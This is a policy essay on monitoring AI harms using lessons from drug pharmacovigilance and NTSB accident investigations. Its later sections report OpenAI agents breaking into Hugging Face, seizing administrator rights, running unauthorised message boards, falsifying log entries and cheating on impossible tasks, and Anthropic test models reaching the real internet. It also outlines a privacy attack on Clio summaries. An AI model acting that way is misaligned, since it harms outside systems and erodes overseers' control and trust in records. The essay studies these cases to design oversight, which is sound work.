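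The monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act has a counterpart in the Code of Practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies a method of analysis, so two companies could measure the same harm in incompatible ways. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information it needs to check whether a provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act. Article 40 of the DSA will cover ChatGPT. Neither the EU nor the United States requires every large developer to send a regulator a standard set of usage figures, though there are narrower duties, such as those in some chatbot safety laws.

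### A minimum data set

Four items would let a regulator calculate rates of harm and check them.

| Item | What the developer would supply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Monthly users, conversations and agent sessions, by product and broad purpose | Turn counts of harm into rates |
| Flagged harm | Flags, refusals and account closures in agreed categories, with definitions and estimated error rates | Find uses that need attention |
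| Changes | Dates of changes to models, classifiers and other safeguards | Separate changes in harm from changes in measurement |
| Audit sample | Conversations for an independent auditor to read, including some that no classifier flagged | Test the reported rates |

Suppose a developer flags 20 conversations per million for dangerous medical advice in March and 40 in April. If it introduced a more sensitive classifier on 1 April, the model may have behaved as before. An auditor could check whether the classifier caused the increase by running it on the March sample.

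A purely random sample would miss most rare harms. At the rate Anthropic reported for breaches of its election rules, 10,000 random conversations would contain an average of 0.2 cases. The auditor would therefore need extra conversations from groups where problems are likely, such as groups that a model scored as concerning but the classifiers seldom flagged.

The developer would have to set the sample aside quickly. Anthropic deletes consumers' conversations within 30 days unless it has flagged them or the users have agreed to let it train models on them, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude's policy with new data training choices*. An auditor who arrived six weeks after the conversations took place would find only those exceptions, which would not be a representative sample.

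Small developers could be exempt. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI laws can set thresholds by number of users as well as by computing costs, and that officials should be able to revise both the thresholds and what they measure.

### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and even a summary of their conversations can reveal private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio, run on the researchers' own computers with invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attack recovered the target's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases, but succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

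Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and any planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. In a two-week audit, specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit overlooked people with inside knowledge of a study, such as the researchers or their acquaintances. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, but the objection would be stronger against monthly reports to a regulator, because everyone would know the dates and questions in advance.

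Differential privacy offers firmer protection because it sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result, usually by adding random noise. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply to Clio's detailed descriptions, but *Urania* (2025) describes a system that achieves it by working from keywords. Noise would barely affect a total in the millions but could make a count of five useless. Developers could therefore publish exposure figures with a formal privacy guarantee, but an auditor would still have to read conversations to investigate rare harms. The law could limit that access to a few people, require them to work on the developer's own systems, and forbid them to keep copies.

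Trade secrets are easier to protect. Figures on use by sector could show competitors where demand is unmet, but a regulator could publish them after a delay or in broad ranges. Complete secrecy would be a mistake because, according to Stein and colleagues, it has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. Publishing details of misuse could also help attackers. In its pilot, Anthropic shared most descriptions of what users had attempted but withheld descriptions of how they got round its safeguards, and regulators could adopt the same rule.

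A government might also use the data to find out who had asked about a protest or an abortion. This is technically possible, because Anthropic's safety staff can already trace results to accounts. A company's own restrictions may not last. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of geographical analysis as one of Clio's safeguards, but the June 2026 Economic Index compares countries.

A law could bar the regulator from receiving names or passing conversations to the police, and require it to publish every question it asks. A later government could repeal those limits, so collecting little data would be safer. Three of the four items are totals and dates, and the developer could delete the audit sample after the audit.

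## How many reports become a safety signal

Drug regulators seldom know how many people have taken a medicine, so they often look for safety signals with disproportionality analysis, which needs only the reports. If a reaction makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs, it may be worth investigating whether the drug causes the reaction.

### The two-by-two table

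Analysts can only compare reports that describe a reaction in the same terms. Drug regulators therefore code each report with MedDRA, a medical dictionary whose five levels range from specific terms to broad groups such as heart disorders. A patient's "couldn't catch my breath" and a doctor's "short of breath" are both filed under "dyspnoea".

Analysts then sort every report in the database into four groups. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) events* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for Definity, a contrast agent for heart scans. The table below uses invented numbers.

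| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of reports on the drug by its share of reports on all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = 3% / 0.5% = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds, meaning the number of reports that mention the reaction divided by the number that don't:

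ROR = ad/bc = (30 × 199,000) / (970 × 1,000) ≈ 6.15

The two results are close because the reaction appears in only a small share of the reports. The 95% confidence interval for this ROR runs from about 4.3 to 8.9, and most of its width comes from the smallest cell, a.

### Thresholds and small counts

Zhang, Wen and Li (2025), in *A real-world disproportionality analysis of Tenofovir Alafenamide (TAF)*, apply common thresholds for four measures.

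| Measure | Threshold for a signal |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | Lower limit of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| Information component (IC) | Lower limit of the 95% interval above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) | Lower limit of the interval above 2 |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected by chance. In the worked example it is about 122, so the pair passes easily. Researchers vary these rules, and Jiang and colleagues, for instance, drop the PRR's minimum of 2 and require only that its confidence interval lie above 1.

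Under the PRR and ROR rules, three reports can be enough for a signal. A ratio based on three reports is fragile, because a single duplicate would raise it by about a third. The IC and the EBGM, which are Bayesian measures, reduce this problem. They compare the number of reports with the number expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, which is about 5 in the worked example. They start by assuming that the two numbers match and move away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1.

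A simple version of shrinkage adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports before dividing one by the other. If a database holds 3 reports and 0.1 would be expected by chance, the raw ratio is 30 and the adjusted ratio is 5.8. With 300 reports and 10 expected, the raw ratio is also 30, but the adjusted ratio is 28.6.

Without such an adjustment, small counts can produce alarming figures. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide with liraglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. This easily passed the ROR threshold, but it was based on very few reports, and its confidence interval ran from 7 to 47. The researchers warned that the estimate was probably unstable.

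Testing many reactions at once also produces false alarms by chance. Jiang and colleagues found 104 signals for Definity, but 21 were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### What a ratio cannot show

A reporting ratio does not measure risk, because it leaves out how many people took the drug. The 30 cases in the worked example give a PRR of 6.0 whether they occurred among ten thousand users (one in 333) or ten million (one in 333,333). The ratio can also rise when a drug becomes safer. If the manufacturer fixed an unrelated side effect and the drug's other reports fell from 970 to 470, the PRR would double to 12.

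A high ratio also doesn't show that the drug caused the reaction. Zhang and colleagues studied an antiviral for hepatitis B, and some of their highest ratios were for signs of hepatitis B itself. Rising levels of the virus's DNA, for example, had an ROR of 292. Patients take the drug because they have the disease, so signs of it appear in their reports.

Even a specialist who examines an individual case may misjudge the cause. In a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, investigators who did not know which patients were receiving the drug attributed five deaths to it, but three of those patients had been taking a placebo (Ueda 2026, *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*).

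Reports about other products can hide a signal, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose the comparison group in the worked example gains 10,000 reports about one notorious drug, and half of them mention the reaction. The reaction's share of reports about other drugs rises from 0.5% to 2.9%. The PRR for the drug of interest therefore falls from 6.0 to 1.05, although nothing about that drug has changed.

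Analysts can reduce masking by comparing a drug with similar ones, but the result depends on which drug they choose. Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, calculated an ROR of 1.85 for panic attacks with semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, against all other drugs in the FDA's database. Against dulaglutide, a related diabetes drug, the ROR was 5.08. It was higher because panic attacks appear in only 5.2 of every 10,000 reports on dulaglutide, compared with 14.0 of every 10,000 on drugs in general. But the two drugs' users also differ, since more semaglutide users take the drug to lose weight. After adjustment for age, sex and the reason for treatment, the ROR against dulaglutide fell to 2.82.

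Publicity can also create or enlarge a signal. After patients in New Zealand switched to a generic antidepressant, television reports described side effects that some patients blamed on the drug. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, one of the effects mentioned on air, rose from an average of 0.4 to 24. Some patients may have felt worse, since expecting a side effect can help produce it, but the drug itself did not change.

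A fall in reports after a regulator acts can overstate how much safer a product has become. Reports on Definity peaked at 624 in 2007, the year the FDA added a prominent warning, and fell to 9 in 2011. Jiang and colleagues suggest that doctors were using it less and more cautiously. The fall therefore doesn't show how much safer each use became, which a regulator would need to know to judge whether the warning worked.

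### Suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs

Semaglutide, liraglutide and dulaglutide are GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of drugs for diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began reviewing whether these drugs cause suicidal thoughts or self-harm. About 150 reports prompted the review, according to Ueda. The FDA opened its own investigation the same month. A Reuters search, described in KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*, found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the FDA's database since 2010. The concern was biologically plausible because the drugs can reach the brain and earlier studies had linked some other weight-loss drugs to self-harm.

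*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) covers reports in the WHO's global database up to August 2023. Of 30,527 reports on semaglutide, 94 mentioned suicidal thoughts. The ROR was 1.45, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.77, which passed the ROR threshold. A rule that required a PRR of at least 2 would not have flagged these reports. For completed suicide, the ROR was 0.10.

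The signal also weakened when Schoretsanitis and colleagues left out reports on people who were taking antidepressants. It no longer met both of their criteria, so people who already had depression may account for part of it. But the ROR rose to 5.56 when the comparison was with dapagliflozin, another diabetes drug, and the researchers called for urgent clarification.

More reports could not have settled whether the drugs caused suicidal thoughts. In January 2024 the FDA (2024) explained that the reports often contained limited information and that other factors can also lead to such thoughts. Clinical trials had shown no association, but they contained so few cases that the agency could not rule out a small risk. It therefore pooled the trials and began a study in Sentinel, its network of insurance and hospital records.

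The FDA (2026) announced the results on 13 January 2026. The pooled analysis covered 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. The Sentinel study compared about 1.16 million people who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found no increased risk of intentional self-harm.

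The FDA then asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. The labels had carried that warning since approval because of experience with older weight-loss drugs, not because of the reports, and the versions for diabetes never carried it. Monitoring therefore helped remove a precaution from three products, two and a half years after the investigation began.

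Independent analyses of trials agree with the FDA, though they are less precise. Healio's *Meta-analysis* (2025) describes one that found 33 suicide-related events on GLP-1 drugs and 27 on placebo. In *Impact of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists on Suicide Behavior*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 25 trials and estimated a relative risk of 0.84. Their 95% interval, from 0.54 to 1.32, does not rule out an increase of about a third.

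Whether liraglutide appeared to be linked to suicidal thoughts depended on how the evidence was collected. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality* cites an ROR of 3.26 for suicidal thoughts in the FDA's database. In the approval trials, such thoughts were recorded as a side effect in 0.27% of participants on liraglutide and 0.10% on placebo, according to Schoretsanitis and colleagues. But when researchers analysed a standard questionnaire that asked these 5,325 participants the same questions, the figure was 1.0% in both groups.

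Ueda notes that many trials excluded people at high risk of suicide, and that health records capture suicidal thoughts, the original concern, less completely than self-harm. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* found a larger signal for suicidal thoughts in reports from health professionals, so publicity among patients may not explain all of it. But publicity may also influence health professionals, and their reports lack a comparison group of people who took a different treatment. The trials and Sentinel had comparison groups, so they deserve more weight. They support the FDA's conclusion for most patients, but that conclusion is less certain for people with serious psychiatric illness.

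### Exposure and AI incident counts

Counts of AI incidents have the same weaknesses, and the number of people using AI has grown much faster than the number taking most drugs. If reported incidents with a chatbot rise from 100 to 180 in a year while its use triples, the rate of reported incidents relative to use falls by 40%. The lower half of the table adds an assumption about how many incidents people report.

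| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 180 |
| Sessions | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Reported incidents per billion sessions | 100 | 60 |
| Share of incidents that people report | 10% | 5% |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| All incidents per billion sessions | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The number of reports rises by 80%, but the reported rate falls by 40%, so the chatbot appears to have become safer. But if the share of incidents that people report has halved, from 10% to 5%, the true rate has risen by 20%. The true rate would have risen if people reported any share below 6% in the second year.

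Shares this low are realistic, since in the median study of drug reactions 94% went unreported. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between an AI incident and a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise the AI's part in it, a record must survive, and that record must reach a person who reports it. The report must then be found and accepted as within the database's scope. If each filter let through half the incidents that reached it, the database would contain 1.6% of all incidents. The share could fall as users get used to a chatbot's mistakes, or rise after a famous lawsuit.

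### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to classify trends despite these gaps.

1. Define the question: specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For example, an analyst might ask in how many conversations a year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, among US users who seek support about it.
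2. Estimate harm and exposure in two periods: measure them directly if possible, or else combine partial sources or ask experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, make no estimate.
3. Compare the trends: if harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per use has risen.
4. Classify the result, and calculate how likely each category is given the uncertainty in the estimates.

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
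|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Mitigating: monitor closely |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating: needs targeted measures | Receding: continue the current strategy |

A trend is "unclassifiable" when the evidence is inconclusive. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams received this label because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues favoured "mitigating" for chatbots and self-harm, but still put the chance of "escalating" at about 10% and of "unclassifiable" at 32%. Total harm can also grow while a trend is "mitigating", as it did in that case.

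The framework's main weakness is its treatment of reporting bias. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out between periods. That is correct if people report the same share of incidents, say 10%, in both years. But in the invented example the share changes, so the reported figures would put the chatbot under "mitigating" when the true figures would put it under "escalating", and a regulator would choose the wrong response.

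The reporting share can change over time. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024. Over the same periods, the rate for empagliflozin, a diabetes drug of another class, fell from 5.8 to 3.7. Melamed and colleagues think publicity is a likely reason, although they cannot rule out changes in who took the drug. Analysts using the framework should therefore test how much the reporting share would have to change to alter the category.

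### Versions, repeated flaws and coding

A drug usually keeps the same active ingredient while it is on sale, but a developer can replace a chatbot's model within weeks. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, then about 20% in August and September and 8% from October. An average for the year would not accurately describe any of these versions, and an analyst who found the problem in December might be investigating a model that most people no longer used.

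Analysts could separate the reports by model version, but each count would be smaller. If the 30 reports in the worked example were split evenly among ten versions, each version would have only three, the minimum for a signal.

One flaw in an AI system can also affect many users at once. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that reports are independent, which is roughly true when patients in different places react to a drug. But thirty complaints about a chatbot may all come from one faulty update that lasted an afternoon. The complaints would then be weak evidence about the model in general, though good evidence of that fault, and the usual confidence interval would be too narrow.

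Mengesha and colleagues had a related problem when they counted self-harm cases. The 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database represented two instances of harm, while those for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each summarised many cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The monitor groups news coverage within a four-day window, so a story that runs for weeks can appear as several incidents. A database could avoid much of this confusion by having one field for the number of separate faults and another for the number of people affected.

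AI also has no agreed equivalent of MedDRA. If a chatbot tells a user to stop taking insulin, one database may list the case under misinformation and another under physical injury. An analyst who combines the databases may find too few cases in either category to detect a signal. Sidhu and colleagues think several classification schemes can be useful, but everyone who reports to a regulator would have to apply the same ones.

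With shared codes, analysts could use disproportionality analysis on AI even when developers withhold usage figures. For example, they could compare the share of one chatbot's reports that involve self-harm with the share for other chatbots. AI incident data is currently too sparse for this. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, whereas Melamed and colleagues had more than 9.5 million drug reports to compare with semaglutide's. Masking would also be a serious problem, because a few chatbots have most of the users and their reports could dominate the comparison group.

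## Investigating the cause of a failure

A safety signal suggests that a product may be causing harm, and an incident report shows that something went wrong at least once. A regulator usually can't tell from either which rule would have prevented the harm, because an event can have several possible causes, each with a different remedy.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 17 months and found that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, factory staff had opened the panel without making the required record, and Boeing had not trained or supervised them well enough to follow its procedure for removing parts. The Federal Aviation Administration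 (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, had failed to make Boeing correct repeated breaches of that procedure. Without the investigation, a regulator might have required a stronger panel, which would not have corrected any of these failures.

People can misread AI incidents in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four security tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A duty to check a test's network connections would address that cause better than a new limit on the model.

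To help rule-makers, investigators have to secure the evidence before it disappears, establish the cause of the failure and tell specific organizations what to change. Aviation has the most developed system for this.

### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent in 1975. The department's own rules and decisions can contribute to an accident, as those of its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did in the Boeing case, and an investigator who worked for the department might hesitate to say so.

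After an accident, federal regulations require the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The board can subpoena other evidence. Its engineers examine broken parts in its laboratory, and in 2025 they read data from 529 recorders and other devices.

Without such evidence, the cause may stay unknown. In October 2024 a streetcar near Boston passed a red signal, went through a switch far above the speed limit and derailed. It had no cameras, so investigators could not determine why the operator had failed to drive safely. They pressed the transit authority to install cameras, and in April 2025 it began fitting them to all its streetcars.

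The board also separates its findings of cause from liability. US law bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Injured passengers can still sue and use the facts investigators collected, but not the board's conclusions. This resembles a safe harbour, and it gives companies less reason to dispute the board's conclusions.

Each recommendation goes to a named recipient, such as the FAA or an airline. The board's staff assess the reply, and board members vote on whether it is acceptable. The recommendation stays in a public database, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says the board follows it until it is closed, usually after several years. If a transport agency refuses, the law requires the board's annual report to summarise the agency's reply and explain why it was unacceptable.

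### How often regulators accept the recommendations

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. The board's figures for 2025 show how federal agencies responded. The first two columns cover recommendations closed during the year, and the third covers those still open at year-end.

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Open, unacceptable response |
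|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Road safety agency (NHTSA) | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| All transport department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The 82% figure is a poor guide to how often investigations change general rules. It excludes open recommendations, including those in the last column, and it counts recommendations that asked for little. For example, the pipeline regulator satisfied one by publishing a bulletin that encouraged, but did not require, companies to adopt safety management systems.

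The FAA's record is also worse than the overall figure suggests. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by student and television journalists, covers 1,396 aviation recommendations that the board had sent the FAA since 2000. Nearly 25% had ended in an unacceptable response or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

The FAA refused one recommendation to change a general rule. In 2019 the board asked it to bring all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards, and to end an exception that lets some of them operate under lighter rules. The FAA replied that it had since required commercial air tour operators to have safety management systems. The board answered that these systems could not substitute for common standards and did not remove the exception. The board had found the cause and named the rule to change, but it could not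 make the FAA change it. In 2025 it closed the recommendation as unacceptable because the FAA planned no further action.

In another case, a quick local measure was followed by a long wait for a wider one. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Less than six weeks later the board sent the FAA two urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic near the airport, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The board's staff also used evidence that monitoring had already collected, searching safety reports and position data for earlier close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters.

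The NTSB finished its full investigation in early 2026. It blamed airspace design, FAA and Army oversight, air traffic procedures and collision-avoidance technology, and made 50 recommendations, some of which need legislation. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that the board objected to the original House bill partly because it did not require more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. Six months after the investigation ended, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited Congress with historic steps but complained that it had left for its August recess without passing a final bill. If Congress does require the equipment, the deaths may explain why it acted, but the investigation would better explain its choice of that requirement.

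### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

No independent public body investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates air accidents, so outsiders usually need the company's permission to investigate. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI investigated the breach itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. Both accounts were published on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside one 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

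METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the design of the test had contributed to their behavior.

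The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. In the Boeing case, investigators found the cause by asking similar questions about the company's procedures and oversight.

OpenAI shared evidence generously within those limits. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. About 285 early transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, while a later set of 1,196 covered nearly all the agents that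 had used the main message board.

METR could not test the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

Some of the evidence had already been erased. Agents had gained administrator access to a shared software repository on 26 June, and an outage there led to a security investigation on 5 July. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages agents had left in the old one. It approved restarting the experiments the next day, and the attack grew out of the new runs. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. Replacing a compromised system is sensible, but OpenAI could have copied the messages first. Airlines, by comparison, must keep wreckage for the NTSB.

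The surviving records were not fully secure. By the time OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

Another weakness was that METR had so much evidence that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis once missed a large amount of data and once reported differences between datasets that did not exist. The model also tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view. METR caught these problems but expects that others remain, and it could not exclude deliberate deception by the model. Using models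 from several developers would be a useful check, though it would not replace human reading.

METR's most useful findings for a rule-maker are about how OpenAI ran the test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked as the instructions require, and METR thinks these impossible tasks encouraged cheating. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and they shared a repository that did not keep users' activity separate. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

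OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether important material was missing. It says that none was, except where the report notes it. METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected its drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, argued that the investigation could not be called independent because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought it much better than having only the company's account. Both are right, and the remedy is to give outside investigators a legal right of access.

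METR recommends involving independent researchers early and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But the agreement left repairs to OpenAI, so unlike an NTSB investigation, this one did not produce proposed changes that named bodies are expected to respond to.

### GovAI's proposals

AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already include a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident, send updates every four weeks until it is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. They must keep the documents for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But the company does this analysis itself, and although the AI Office can also investigate, as it is doing with the Hugging Face breach, it may be reluctant to find fault with the rules it enforces.

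GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. As with reporting duties, the threshold should cover more than injuries. Unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would be a clearer test. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, goes further and proposes a permanent independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. A permanent body could compare cases and build up expertise more easily than a new team formed for each incident.

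GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. Sidhu and colleagues divide the necessary records into technical and organisational ones. Technical records show what users asked, what agents did, and how their tasks or permissions changed. Organisational records show who approved a change, which safeguards were in place and what risks the company had accepted. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could use technical records to learn how the agents communicated, but they would need organisational records to learn why OpenAI restarted the experiments when it did.

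Developers need to keep these records for a long time. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents, and did not discover one from January until August. If it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, nobody could have investigated that incident. The law should also require a company to preserve the relevant records as soon as it suspects a serious incident, and to store a copy where its AI agents cannot change it. Long retention would threaten privacy if it covered ordinary users' conversations, so the case for it is strongest for tests and internal use, which involve few or no private users.

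Another proposal is more reliable attribution, which means tracing an action to a particular agent, the model it ran on and whoever launched it. METR tested attribution by looking for the transcript that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. It could do this only because it had OpenAI's transcripts, which a company under attack would not have. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems agents use may not keep enough information to trace their actions. A standard identifier in every agent's logs would help, as long as the agent could not alter it.

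Finally, GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether developers follow those plans, and that other developers learn the lessons. The NTSB's public tracking is a good model for the checks. The lessons matter to other developers because they may run the same benchmark or give their agents a similar shared repository. A repair plan would still bind only one company, so the investigator should also be able to recommend changes to a general rule and require the regulator to reply within a fixed time.

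### Objections to independent investigations

A detailed report could help attackers repeat a breach. To reduce this risk, an investigator could publish the findings about management and oversight straight away but withhold technical details until the affected companies had fixed the weakness. An investigator's copy of the logs would also be another target for theft. METR's team avoided much of this risk by working on OpenAI's premises.

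Companies also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. Paraphrases could replace most of the excerpts, but the training context might bear on the cause. In aviation, which faces a similar conflict, investigators can hear cockpit recordings that the law forbids them to release, and the NTSB publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. The investigator of an AI failure should likewise decide what is relevant, though the public need not see everything.

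Expertise is a harder problem, because many of the people who understand these systems work for the developers. The NTSB partly solves this by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to an investigation under its direction, while excluding their lawyers and insurers. It also reserves its fullest process for a few cases. Of the 1,436 investigation reports it completed in 2025, board members adopted only 18, and staff issued the rest. For 2026, it requested $145 million for 445 full-time staff across all kinds of transport. An AI body that handled a few serious cases a year could start much smaller, though it would need to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff.

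The strongest objection is that investigations are too slow, since a developer may have retired a model long before a 17-month investigation ends. But METR published four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, and the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before its final report. An AI investigator could publish a short account after a month and a fuller one later. Findings about a particular model may be outdated by the time the fuller account appears, but a finding that a company restarted tests too soon or failed to separate its agents can still apply to the next model. Investigators would need to run the original model again to study its behaviour, so the duty to preserve evidence should include keeping a secure copy of the model.

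## Powers to act on a single product or company

An authority that has traced harm to one product can usually act under its existing powers. It has to persuade or compel only one company, and the measure can be as small as an extra paragraph on a label. Monitoring leads to action most reliably when the action concerns a single product or company, and the best figures on how often this happens are for drugs.

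### The FDA's powers over drugs

Until 2007, the FDA could only ask a company to change a drug's label. If the company refused, the agency's main recourse was to withdraw approval, which would also have taken the drug away from patients it helped. After the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress gave the FDA powers stronger than a request but short of withdrawing approval.

The agency can now require a company to study a serious risk after approval. It must first find that it could not assess the risk using adverse event reports and Sentinel, its network of insurance and hospital records. It may require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not be enough. The company has to propose a timetable and report on its progress.

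The FDA can also require a company to run a programme to control a serious risk. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so a patient who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacist may dispense it. If a drug is already on sale, the company normally has 120 days to propose a programme. The law then requires the company to assess how well the programme works within 18 months, within three years and in the seventh year.

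Label changes have the shortest deadlines. The FDA can require a label change when it learns of "new safety information", which may come from adverse event reports, trials or surveillance of health records.

1. The FDA notifies the company of a risk that it thinks the label should mention.
2. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should stay as it is.
3. If the FDA disagrees with the reply, the two sides have up to 30 days for discussions, unless the agency extends them.
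4. The FDA then has 15 days to order a change.
5. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

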